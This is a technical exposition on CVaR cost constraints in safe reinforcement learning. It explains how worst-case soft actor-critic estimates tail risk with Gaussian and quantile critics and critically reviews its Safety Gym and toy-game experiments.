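Some advantages of coherence do not carry over to reinforcement learning. In Rockafellar's setting, coherent measures preserve convexity, which makes an optimisation problem easier to solve because every local optimum is also global. This helps only if the cost is already convex in the decision variables, and the cost of a neural-network policy is generally not convex in the network's weights.

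Coherence also does not guarantee that choosing at random between two safe policies is safe. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 10 at $\alpha=0.1$. If the agent picks between them with a fair coin before each episode, 0.5% of episodes cost 100 and 50% cost 10. The worst tenth then averages 14.5, so both policies satisfy a CVaR budget of 10 but the mixture exceeds it. This cannot happen under an expected-cost constraint, because the mean of a mixture lies between the two means.

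### The two-step example

Yang and colleagues use the two-step problem described earlier to argue for a tail criterion. Each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, so an episode exceeds the budget of 1.95 only if the agent moves twice. Their policy, which moves with probability 0.9 at each step, exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes.

Suppose the agent must move with the same probability $p$ at both steps. The mean cost is $2p$, so the expected-cost constraint allows $p=0.975$. At that value about 95% of episodes exceed the budget.

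Now limit CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ instead. The agent moves twice with probability $p^2$. If $p^2$ is 0.1 or more, the whole worst tenth costs 2, which is over the budget. Below that, the worst tenth consists of all the episodes that cost 2 and some that cost 1, as long as at least a tenth of episodes include a move. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(C)=\frac{2p^2+1\times(0.1-p^2)}{0.1}=1+10p^2\le 1.95,$$

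so $p^2\le 0.095$ and $p$ is at most about 0.31. The probability of exceeding the budget falls to 9.5%, and the expected return falls from 1.95 to about 0.62.

The example is a weaker argument for CVaR than it looks. No episode can exceed the budget by more than 0.05, so the original policy's CVaR is 2, only 2.6% over the budget. Removing that excess reduces the return by about two thirds. The example does show how often a policy can exceed a budget that it meets on average, but a chance constraint is the criterion that limits this frequency. CVaR is more useful when the excesses are large.

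Much of the lost return also comes from requiring the same $p$ at both steps. An agent that always moves at the first step and moves with probability 0.095 at the second also has a CVaR of 1.95, but an expected return of 1.095.

### How much a CVaR limit rules out

Suppose costs are never negative and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. Take any cost level $x$ above $d$. If a fraction $\alpha$ or more of episodes cost at least $x$, then every episode in the worst fraction $\alpha$ would cost at least $x$, and CVaR would exceed $d$. So fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes reach $x$, and all of them lie in the tail. The rest of the tail costs at least zero, which gives

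$$d\ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \ge\ \frac{x\,P(C\ge x)}{\alpha},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(C\ge x)\le\frac{\alpha d}{x}.$$

This is Markov's inequality applied to the tail, and it is stronger than the bound from a mean limit by a factor of $1/\alpha$. With $d=25$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the two compare as follows:

| Episode cost of at least | Largest share with mean ≤ 25 | Largest share with CVaR ≤ 25 |
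|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 250 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |

A mean budget of 2.5 would give the same bounds but exclude the steady policy. The CVaR limit allows that policy because its worst tenth of episodes averages only 10. The main practical advantage of CVaR over a lower mean budget is that it permits small, regular costs while giving the same bounds on severe episodes.

The CVaR limit alone gives no stronger bound, because a policy that incurs a cost of $x$ with probability $\alpha d/x$ and zero otherwise has a CVaR of exactly $d$.

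### CVaR is still an average

Suppose a policy has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000, where every step is unsafe, and zero cost in the others. Its mean cost is 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 100 of every 1,000 episodes. Only one of those has any cost, so CVaR is 10. At $\alpha=0.01$, CVaR averages only the worst 10 episodes and is 100. The policy therefore meets a budget of 25 on the mean and on CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, but exceeds it on CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$.

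CVaR averages cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so it dilutes a rare catastrophe, though less than the overall mean does. Adding an extra cost of $L$ to a fraction $p<\alpha$ of episodes raises CVaR by at most $pL/\alpha$, and by exactly that if episodes otherwise cost nothing. A budget of 25 at $\alpha=0.1$ can therefore allow a cost of 1,000 as often as once in 400 episodes. With the same budget at $\alpha=0.01$, the limit is once in 4,000.

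VaR and the conditional-mean definition both do worse on this example. VaR is zero at both tail fractions. At $\alpha=0.1$, since VaR is zero and every episode costs at least zero, the conditional-mean definition counts all 1,000 episodes as the tail and gives 1, the same as the ordinary mean.

"Worst-case" in worst-case soft actor-critic therefore refers to a tail of chosen size. Yang and colleagues allow any $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, their criterion is the expected-cost constraint. It becomes the highest cost that the policy incurs with positive probability only in the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

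There are good reasons to stop short of the worst-case limit. Rockafellar uses the example of a building that has to withstand storms, floods and earthquakes. There may be no design that survives every conceivable one, and a criterion that depends only on the worst outcome does not measure how the building performs in ordinary conditions. Flet-Berliac and Basu (2022), in *SAAC*, describe minimax criteria as often too conservative in practice and harder to optimise, and Lee and colleagues say that researchers often prefer to consider events with significant probability. However, a literal worst case needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them.

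Algorithms based on soft actor-critic have a further difficulty because their policies sample actions at random, and any action in the robot's range has some chance of being chosen. If a hazard is within reach, there is a tiny probability that the robot drives into it and stays there for most of the episode. The policy could not then meet an almost-sure budget of 25 while it remains random, however rarely this happens.

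### Choosing the tail fraction and the budget

Rockafellar and Uryasev list 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 as the commonly considered tail fractions. These are conventions from finance, but a robot designer has to start from the harm that matters. To ensure that at most a fraction $q$ of episodes have a cost of $x$ or more, the designer can use the tail bound and choose $\alpha$ and $d$ so that $\alpha d\le qx$, with $d<x$.

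If at most one episode in 1,000 may cost 500 or more, $\alpha d$ must be at most 0.5. Two settings that satisfy this are $\alpha=0.1$ with $d=5$ and $\alpha=0.02$ with $d=25$. They give the same guarantee about severe episodes, but the first setting excludes the steady policy and the second allows it. For nonnegative costs, any policy that meets the first constraint also meets the second. If small, regular costs are acceptable, the smaller tail fraction with the larger budget is the better choice in theory.

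A smaller $\alpha$ is harder to use because the CVaR estimate depends on less data. Of 100 test episodes, ten fall in the worst 10% and only two in the worst 2%. Tangri and Calliess show that CVaR estimates become unstable during training when the permitted probability of violation is small. A very small $\alpha$ may give the algorithm too little to learn from, even when it matches the designer's concern exactly.

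The budget $d$ should reflect how much harm is tolerable in a typical bad episode. Reusing a benchmark's mean budget for CVaR makes the constraint stricter unless cost is the same in every episode, so a fall in return is partly due to the stricter constraint. When costs are discrete, a small change in $d$ can also have a large effect. In the two-step example, raising the budget from 1.95 to 2 removes the constraint altogether.

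A designer can also limit CVaR at several tail fractions. Requiring a CVaR of at most 25 at $\alpha=0.1$ and at most 50 at $\alpha=0.01$ would exclude the policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 once in 1,000 episodes, without a tighter limit on the whole worst tenth. Rockafellar shows that the maximum or a weighted average of coherent measures is also coherent; weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions are spectral risk measures. If one kind of event is unacceptable at almost any frequency, it is safer to give that event its own cost and limit its probability directly than to rely on the average of a tail that may consist mostly of harmless episodes.

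## How worst-case soft actor-critic works

Once a designer has chosen $\alpha$ and $d$, the algorithm has to estimate CVaR while the policy keeps changing. Yang and colleagues think sampling would take too many resources when episodes are long. Their 2021 algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), instead takes the estimate from a safety critic, which predicts the whole distribution of future cost rather than only its mean. Training limits the CVaR of that distribution. The 2021 version, WCSAC-GS, assumes the distribution is Gaussian. An extended paper added WCSAC-IQN, which learns the distribution's shape with a quantile network.

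### One training step

Training alternates between acting and learning. Each action adds one transition to the replay buffer: the state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, cost $c$ and next state $s'$. To learn, the agent draws a random batch of stored transitions and makes these updates:

1. It adjusts the reward critics towards the observed reward plus the predicted reward to come.
2. It adjusts the safety critic towards the observed cost plus the predicted distribution of cost to come.
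3. It computes $\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)$, the CVaR of predicted future cost, for the states in the batch and fresh actions from the current policy.
4. It changes the policy to favour actions with high predicted reward and low $\Gamma$.
5. It adjusts the entropy weight $\beta$ and the safety weight $\kappa$.
6. It moves the target networks a small step towards the critics. These are slowly changing copies that supply the predictions for the next state, which keeps the critics from chasing their own latest errors.

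WCSAC trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because a policy tends to find actions whose reward a single critic overestimates. But it trains only one safety critic. If that critic underestimates an action's cost, the policy can exploit the error until new experience corrects it.

### The Gaussian critic

WCSAC-GS uses one network for the mean of future cost, $Q_c(s,a)$, and another for its variance, $V_c(s,a)$. The mean obeys the same Bellman equation as in SAC-Lagrangian, $Q_c(s,a)=c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s',a')]$. The variance has a Bellman equation too:

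$$V_c(s,a)=c^2-Q_c(s,a)^2+2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a')\big]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')^2\big].$$

Substituting the first equation for $Q_c(s,a)$ cancels most of the terms and leaves

$$V_c(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s',a')\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty that remains after the next step. The second is the uncertainty about which next state and action will follow.

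Suppose a robot is about to drive through a narrow gap. With probability 0.9 it gets through and incurs no further cost. With probability 0.1 it gets stuck in a hazard, and the discounted cost from the next step on is 20, which corresponds to about 22 consecutive unsafe steps. The current step has zero cost, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The mean is $0.99\times 2=1.98$. The cost of each outcome is fixed, so only the second term contributes to the variance, which is $0.99^2\times(0.1\times 20^2-2^2)\approx 35.3$, giving a standard deviation of 5.94.

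To train both networks, WCSAC-GS uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Between two Gaussians with means $Q_1,Q_2$ and variances $V_1,V_2$, its square is

$$W_2^2=(Q_1-Q_2)^2+\big(\sqrt{V_1}-\sqrt{V_2}\big)^2.$$

The mean network minimises the first term and the variance network minimises the second. In each case, one distribution is the current prediction and the other is the target from the Bellman equations.

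This loss can underestimate the spread because a stored transition contains only one of the possible next states. At the gap, a transition in which the robot gets through gives a variance target of $0-1.98^2\approx-3.9$. Suppose the program replaces this with zero, since a variance can't be negative. A transition in which the robot gets stuck gives $19.8^2-1.98^2\approx 388$, whose square root is 19.7. The loss compares square roots, so the network learns their average, $0.1\times 19.7\approx 2.0$, while the true standard deviation is 5.94. Averaging the variance targets over next states before taking the root would avoid the bias, but it requires several samples of the next state from the same starting point.

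### From mean and variance to CVaR

For a Gaussian distribution, CVaR has a closed form:

$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)=Q_c(s,a)+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c(s,a)}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with probability $\alpha$ below it. The fraction depends only on $\alpha$, so the designer's choice of tail fraction sets how many standard deviations the algorithm adds to the mean. For the robot at the gap, with the correct mean and variance, this gives:

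| $\alpha$ | Multiplier on $\sqrt{V_c}$ | Gaussian estimate $\Gamma$ | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 12.4 | 19.8 |

WCSAC takes its Gaussian critic and the closed form for CVaR from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019). The agent in that paper has no separate cost signal. It maximises the CVaR of reward in the worst episodes, so its formula subtracts the standard-deviation term that WCSAC adds. Tang et al. chose a Gaussian because the algorithm needs CVaR at every update for every state and action, and a formula takes much less computation than sampling. Their policy also takes $\alpha$ as an input, so one network covers a range of risk levels, whereas WCSAC trains a separate policy for each $\alpha$.

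Tang and colleagues also explain why the policy itself has to change during training. Training an ordinary policy and then picking the action with the best CVaR at each step isn't enough, because the critic's distribution assumes that the agent follows the original policy from the next step onwards. Those later actions can undo the effect of a single cautious one.

The driving simulations show that a very small $\alpha$ can keep a policy from completing its task. In merging tests with faster or denser traffic than in training, the car with $\alpha=0.02$ collided in at most 1% of trials but completed only 1–7% of merges. With $\alpha=0.6$, it collided in at most 2% and completed 70–94%. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

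The 2019 paper prints the multiplier as $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is correct only if $\alpha$ in this expression stands for the normal quantile $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, as in WCSAC's version. Implemented as printed, the formula gives 0.74 at $\alpha=0.1$, less than half the correct value, and 0.29 at $\alpha=1$, where the multiplier should be zero.

### Two peaks and a missing tail

The cost distribution at the gap has two peaks, at 0 and 19.8. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a single peak at 1.98, where no outcome lies, and puts 37% of its probability on negative costs, which are impossible. It underestimates CVaR by more than a third at $\alpha=0.1$ but overestimates it at 0.5 and 0.9, so the same Gaussian critic can be too lenient at one tail fraction and too strict at another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the underestimate in the extended paper and warn that it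 can lead the agent to settle on an unsafe policy.

The dual form of CVaR bounds the underestimate. It reweights outcomes by factors whose variance is at most $1/\alpha-1$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, CVaR exceeds the mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations. At $\alpha=0.1$ the limit is 3 standard deviations, while the Gaussian formula adds only 1.75. At $\alpha=0.01$ the figures are 9.9 and 2.7. The gap example reaches the limit at $\alpha=0.1$, since $1.98+3\times 5.94=19.8$. The Gaussian critic therefore underestimates CVaR most when a rare, severe outcome occurs among harmless ones, which is also the case that motivates a tail criterion.

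### The quantile critic

WCSAC-IQN replaces the two networks with an implicit quantile network, a design that Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018 for rewards. The network takes the state, the action and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and returns the $\tau$-quantile of future cost, $C^\tau(s,a)$, which is the level that cost stays at or below with probability $\tau$. At the gap, the quantile is 0 for $\tau$ below 0.9 and 19.8 for $\tau$ above it. The network can represent both peaks because it isn't limited to one shape of distribution.

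For each transition, training draws two random fractions, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and computes the error

$$\delta=c+\gamma\,C^{\tau'}(s',a')-C^{\tau}(s,a).$$

A positive error means that the prediction was too low. The quantile Huber loss then weights errors according to their sign:

$$\rho_\tau(\delta)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}\big|\,\frac{L_k(\delta)}{k},\qquad L_k(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta|\le k,\\ k\big(|\delta|-\tfrac12 k\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

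The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.9$, the loss gives a weight of 0.9 to predictions that are too low and 0.1 to those that are too high. If the loss were simply the weighted absolute error, it would be minimized when 10% of targets lay above the prediction, which is the definition of the 0.9-quantile. The algorithm draws several values of $\tau$ and $\tau'$ for each transition and combines the losses of all pairs.

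The Huber part makes the loss quadratic for errors up to the threshold $k$, which smooths training. Yang and colleagues, who use $k=1$ in their Safety Gym experiments, note that the loss can bias the distribution and leave a correction to future work. At the gap, even a perfect fit to this loss would give a CVaR of about 19.3 at $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 19.8. The relative error is larger for small costs. If the cost were either 0 or 1, with the same probabilities, the estimate would be about 0.7 instead of 1.

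To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws $K$ fractions from the top $\alpha$ of the range and averages the predicted quantiles:

$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)\approx\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}C^{\tilde\tau_i}(s,a),\qquad \tilde\tau_i\sim U([1-\alpha,\,1]).$$

This estimates the CVaR integral by sampling. Only this estimate is restricted to the tail; the loss still uses fractions from the whole range, so the network learns the full distribution. The algorithm listing in Yang's dissertation gives the sampling range as $[\alpha,1]$, which contradicts the text. At $\alpha=0.1$, that range would average the top 90% of outcomes, and the estimate at the gap would be 2.2.

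With a flexible shape, risk and its gradient have to be estimated from $K$ samples. Tang and colleagues had objected that this takes much more computation than a closed form. The extreme quantiles are also the hardest to learn. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is $\varepsilon$, the error in CVaR is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about $3.2\,\varepsilon$ at $\alpha=0.1$ and $10\,\varepsilon$ at $\alpha=0.01$. The bound allows for all of the critic's error falling in the tail.

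### Updating the policy and the safety weight

The policy update is the same with either critic. It minimises

$$J_\pi=\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\kappa\,\Gamma(s,a,\alpha)\big],$$

which is SAC-Lagrangian's loss with $\Gamma$ in place of the mean cost $Q_c$. The loss pulls the policy towards one that chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp\big((Q_r-\kappa\Gamma)/\beta\big)$. Actions with better scores become more likely, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the preference sharper.

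Suppose the robot can drive through the gap for a predicted reward of 12 or take a detour for a predicted reward of 10. The detour's future cost is always 1, so its mean and CVaR are both 1. If $\kappa=0.5$ and we use mean costs, the gap scores $12-0.5\times 1.98\approx 11.0$ and the detour scores 9.5. If we use the Gaussian CVaR estimate at $\alpha=0.1$ instead, the gap scores $12-0.5\times 12.4=5.8$ and the detour still scores 9.5, so the detour is better. At $\beta=1$, the policy that minimises the loss would then choose the detour about 40 times as often as the gap.

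SAC-Lagrangian would also choose the detour if $\kappa$ rose above about 2.0, whereas WCSAC does so above about 0.18. Because the same $\kappa$ applies in every state, a value high enough to steer SAC-Lagrangian away from the gap also heavily penalises small, predictable costs elsewhere. WCSAC can discourage the gap with a smaller $\kappa$ because it also penalises the uncertainty in the gap's cost.

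The safety weight minimises

$$J_s(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,(\bar d-\Gamma(s,a,\alpha))\big],$$

where $\bar d$ is the converted budget, about 2.5 in the usual Safety Gym setting. The weight therefore adapts as in SAC-Lagrangian, but in response to the batch average of $\Gamma$ instead of the mean cost. To keep $\kappa$ positive, the extended version computes it as $\log(1+e^{\theta})$ and adjusts $\theta$. Yang and colleagues usually give the safety weight a higher learning rate than the networks, because the policy otherwise becomes safe too slowly.

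At $\alpha=1$, both versions optimise SAC-Lagrangian's objective. In the Gaussian version, the multiplier goes to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which leaves $\Gamma=Q_c$. The variance network still trains but has no effect. In the quantile version, WCSAC-IQN, the fractions come from the whole range from 0 to 1, so the average over the quantiles is the mean. WCSAC-IQN learns this mean differently from the Gaussian version, so the two can still end up with different policies.

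### States from the buffer instead of whole episodes

WCSAC formally defines safety as $\Gamma(s_t,a_t,\alpha)\le d$ at every step of an episode, but its training loss enforces a weaker condition. $\Gamma$ is a tail measure over outcomes rather than a mean, but the loss averages it over a batch of states before comparing it with the budget $d$, and uses a single safety weight $\kappa$ for all states. For example, if $d$ is 2.5 and $\Gamma$ is 0 in half the states and 5 in the other half, the average equals the budget and $\kappa$ stops rising, although half the states are at twice the budget.

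Those states come from the replay buffer, although a limit on an episode's total cost should apply to its starting state. Yang and colleagues justify using buffer states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as a new start. They add that this works well in practice even when neither condition holds. The buffer also contains states that only earlier policies visited, so an unsafe early policy can influence $\kappa$ after the agent has stopped visiting those states. This effect fades as new experience accumulates.

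More seriously, $\Gamma$ measures only the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose the map determines the cost of an episode. On nine maps out of ten the robot incurs no cost, and on the tenth it always incurs 100. If the sensors reveal the map at the start, the future cost from each starting state is certain, so its CVaR equals its mean at every $\alpha$. Ignoring discounting, the average of $\Gamma$ over the starting states is 10, but the CVaR of whole episodes at $\alpha=0.1$ is 100. Even with a perfect critic, WCSAC would treat this policy exactly as SAC-Lagrangian does.

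Tetteh and Fleming therefore warn that a critic's CVaR from a state and action is not interchangeable with the CVaR of complete episodes. $\Gamma$ also omits the cost already incurred in the episode, so it gives the policy no signal to act more cautiously once the budget is used up.

### Discounted costs and the rescaled budget

The critic predicts discounted cost. If each unsafe step costs 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the discounted total can't exceed 100, even if 1,000 unsafe steps follow. Harm late in an episode hardly affects $\Gamma$ at the start but does affect it in the states shortly before the harm, which is a good reason to train on states from the whole episode.

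Converting the budget from 25 to about 2.5 for 1,000-step episodes assumes that cost falls evenly over time. With mean costs, averaging over the buffer makes this assumption fairly harmless. In an episode with 25 unsafe steps in one block near the middle, the discounted cost is 22 from the start of the block but close to zero from most other states. Averaged over all 1,000 states, it is almost exactly 2.5. But if the block comes at the very beginning, few states come before it and the average is only 0.3, so harm in the first steps has almost no effect on the safety weight.

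The conversion can fail for CVaR even when the risk is spread evenly across the episode. Suppose every step is unsafe with probability 1.5%, independently of the others. The cost of a 1,000-step episode has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3.8, so its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 22, within the budget of 25. The discounted cost has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.86, which gives $\Gamma\approx 3.0$, above the converted budget of 2.5. WCSAC would therefore raise $\kappa$ and give up reward, even though the policy already met the original CVaR limit. This happens because discounting at 0.99 leaves an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and random variation averages out less over 100 steps than over 1,000.

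WCSAC can therefore be too strict when the cost comes from many small, independent risks, and too lenient when the starting state largely determines the episode's total cost. Checking whether a policy is tail-safe requires measuring the costs of complete test episodes, because a policy can meet the training constraint without being tail-safe.

Later work removes some of these approximations. In his dissertation chapter on exploration without a reward signal, Yang drops discounting and adjusts the safety weight using actual costs over a finite number of steps. He does this partly because a discounted budget is hard to choose. Keswani and colleagues keep a discounted quantile critic for the policy update but adjust the safety weight using the CVaR of recent episodes, so that errors in the critic don't directly affect the weight.

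### Convergence and safety during training

Yang and colleagues don't prove that WCSAC converges. They cite the SAC result that each ideal policy update improves the score it optimises, but the proof of that result relies on a Bellman equation for an expected sum, and CVaR doesn't add up over steps the way an expectation does. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks or changing $\kappa$ at the same time as the policy.

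They also don't guarantee safety during training. The agent starts with no information about where the hazards are, and the safety critic learns about them from recorded costs, so the robot usually has to enter hazards before it can learn to avoid them. A small $\alpha$ doesn't prevent this, because the predicted distribution describes randomness in the environment and in the policy's actions but not what Yang calls parametric uncertainty, the error from having too little data. The critic can therefore predict a low cost with low variance in a part of the map the robot has never visited.

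## What the WCSAC experiments found

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC in simulation, in 2021 with the Gaussian critic and in 2023 with both critics. WCSAC usually reduced the safety cost of the worst episodes, but with the Gaussian critic it far exceeded the cost limit on the two hardest tasks, even when the limit applied only to the mean cost.

### One robot and one hazard

In the 2021 test, StaticEnv, the Point robot drives to a fixed goal on a map with one fixed hazard. Only its starting position changes. Each step inside the hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the cost limit is 15. Every step also reduces the reward by 0.2 to encourage a short route. Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm three times, for three million steps each, and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. They pooled the 300 episodes, so the worst tenth is the 30 episodes with the highest cost.

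| Algorithm | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no constraint) | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the budget, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 2.5 times that of SAC, which ignores cost. Each version of WCSAC met the CVaR limit at its own α, but only the version with α = 0.1 kept the cost in the worst tenth below 15. That version's return was 0.70 lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. Since all the algorithms learned to reach the goal and each step reduces the return by 0.2, the gap amounts to about 3.5 extra steps per episode, a short detour around the hazard on this map.

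The worst tenth of episodes contributes a tenth of its average to the overall mean. For SAC-Lagrangian, that contribution is 14.2 out of 14.3, so the other 270 episodes averaged only about 0.1 unsafe steps. For WCSAC at α = 0.1, it is 1.43, which accounts for the whole mean of 1.4 after rounding. For plain SAC, it is 5.7 out of 21.7. The worst tenth averaged about a tenth as many unsafe steps under WCSAC as under SAC-Lagrangian, but those episodes still accounted for nearly all of WCSAC's unsafe steps.

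The table doesn't show how that cost was distributed within the worst tenth of episodes, so the result puts no useful bound on rarer extremes. WCSAC's 30 worst episodes had about 429 unsafe steps in total. Each might have had about 14, or one might have had all 429. In the second case, the policy would still meet its limit at α = 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.01, the average of the three worst episodes, would be about 143.

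Pooling adds another uncertainty because the 300 episodes come from three separately trained policies. If all 429 unsafe steps came from one policy's ten worst episodes, that policy's CVaR would be 42.9, almost three times the budget. SAC-Lagrangian's bad tail might likewise come from one failed training run. Yang notes that robots sometimes got stuck in the hazard early in training, and five episodes stuck for nearly all of the 1,000 steps could account for SAC-Lagrangian's entire cost. CPO also constrains only the mean, yet its worst tenth averaged 58.3, so constraining only the mean does not necessarily lead to a figure as high as 141.8.

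In a second 2021 task, DynamicEnv, the goal and several hazards changed position between episodes. Yang and colleagues report only returns, mean costs and cost rates for this task, so the 2021 evidence about the tails of the cost distribution comes from a single fixed map.

### Two spy games

The 2023 paper uses two toy problems to test whether the shape of the cost distribution matters. A spy goes on a series of missions and chooses a risk level $a$ between 0 and 1 for each. On average, higher risk increases both the cost, which represents the traces left behind, and the reward, which represents the information gained. The cost is uniform between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$, and the reward is uniform between $-0.25+a$ and $0.75+a+0.5a^2$.

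In the first game, Spy-Unimodal, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. The total cost is a sum of many independent amounts, so it is close to Gaussian. At $\alpha=0.1$, both critics kept CVaR below 25, and the quantile critic came closer to the budget. As $\alpha$ fell, both critics left a wider margin below the budget, and their results varied more between training runs. The Gaussian critic was more conservative than the quantile critic at these lower values of $\alpha$.

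This is an easy test of a tail criterion because the worst tenth of careers is barely worse than the average one. If the spy always chooses the same $a$, the total has a mean of $100a$ and a standard deviation of about $2.9a$, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is about $105a$. A limit on the mean allows $a=0.25$, and the same limit on CVaR allows $a=0.238$.

In the second game, Spy-Bimodal, the budget is 15 and a spy has to retire after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Early retirement gives the cost distribution a second peak. Yang and colleagues trained each version five times at a range of tail fractions α. The policies trained with the quantile critic met the CVaR limit at every α, while those trained with the Gaussian critic met it only for α between 0.7 and 1 and exceeded it by more as α fell further.

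Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian shape, but their description of the game gives some reason for doubt. A spy's chance of failing the check is highest when it takes no risk, and even then it is only 22.5%, so most spies carry on and the upper peak is the larger one. Suppose 20% of spies retire with a cost near 0 and 80% finish with a cost of 15. The mean is then 12 and the standard deviation is 6, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 22.5 at α = 0.1, when the true value is 15. That overestimate would make the spy too cautious. If the game works as described, an error in the learned mean or variance is a more likely cause of the failure than the Gaussian shape.

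### PointGoal and CarButton

The harder tests use two level-1 tasks from Safety Gym. In PointGoal, the Point robot drives to a goal past several hazards and a vase. In CarButton, the Car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards, gremlins and the wrong buttons. The budget is 25 in both tasks. Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times, for 4.5 million steps each, and pooled 1,000 test episodes. They tested each critic at α = 1, which limits only the mean, and at α = 0.5, which limits the average of the worst half.

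| Algorithm | PointGoal return | Mean cost | Worst half | CarButton return | Mean cost | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| CPO | 21.5 | 43.0 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 80.2 | 116.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.8 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 35.1 |
| Gaussian, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Quantile, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
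| Gaussian, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 brought the worst half within the budget on both tasks, but it earned only about a third of SAC's return on PointGoal and 3% on CarButton, where the robot probably stayed safe by hardly attempting the task. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no distributional critic, did about as well on PointGoal as the quantile critic at α = 1. It trained for less than half the ten million steps that Ray and colleagues used for it on Point and Car tasks, which may have hurt its results.

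The two quantile rows use the same critic, so the difference between them shows the effect of the tail criterion. On PointGoal, moving from α = 1 to α = 0.5 reduced worst-half cost by 21% and return by 40%. Neither task was tested at α = 0.1, and a worst-half limit protects only weakly against extremes. A CVaR of 25 at α = 0.5 still allows 1.25% of episodes to be unsafe at every step, by the tail bound.

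The quantile critic isn't always the better choice. On a version of StaticEnv with a cost budget of 8, both critics at α = 0.5 kept the average cost in the worst half of episodes within the limit, at 7.3 for the Gaussian critic and 7.2 for the quantile critic. But the Gaussian version earned a higher return, 0.66 compared with 0.40. Yang also reports that the quantile version takes about twice as long per gradient step.

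Some of the worst-half figures look too low. With the Gaussian critic at α = 0.5 on PointGoal, the average cost is 37.2 over all episodes and 38.3 over the worst half, so the better half must average about 36. A difference of two unsafe steps between the halves is surprisingly small when the map changes every episode. It would also put almost every episode over the budget, but Yang and colleagues say this policy produces "some unsafe trajectories". They also say the quantile critic at α = 0.5 had the narrower range of costs, but its halves are further apart, averaging 22.6 and 19.0. Perhaps the calculation averaged some costs before ranking them, which would understate the tail.

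The Gaussian critic failed regardless of these figures, because its mean cost was already over the budget. The quantile critic's success is less certain, because a policy with a mean cost of 20.8 could easily average above 25 in the worst half of its episodes.

The table also gives no measure of variation between the ten training runs. There is little outside evidence from the same period. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) compared their own method with WCSAC on a simulated merging task in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. Over five runs, their method did marginally better in mean reward and mean cost.

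### The falling safety weight

Yang and colleagues plotted the safety weight κ during training to find out why the Gaussian critic failed. With the Gaussian critic on PointGoal and CarButton, κ quickly fell to a small value and stayed there, while the policy's cost levelled off above the budget. With the quantile critic, κ swung sharply at first and then settled as the policy became safe.

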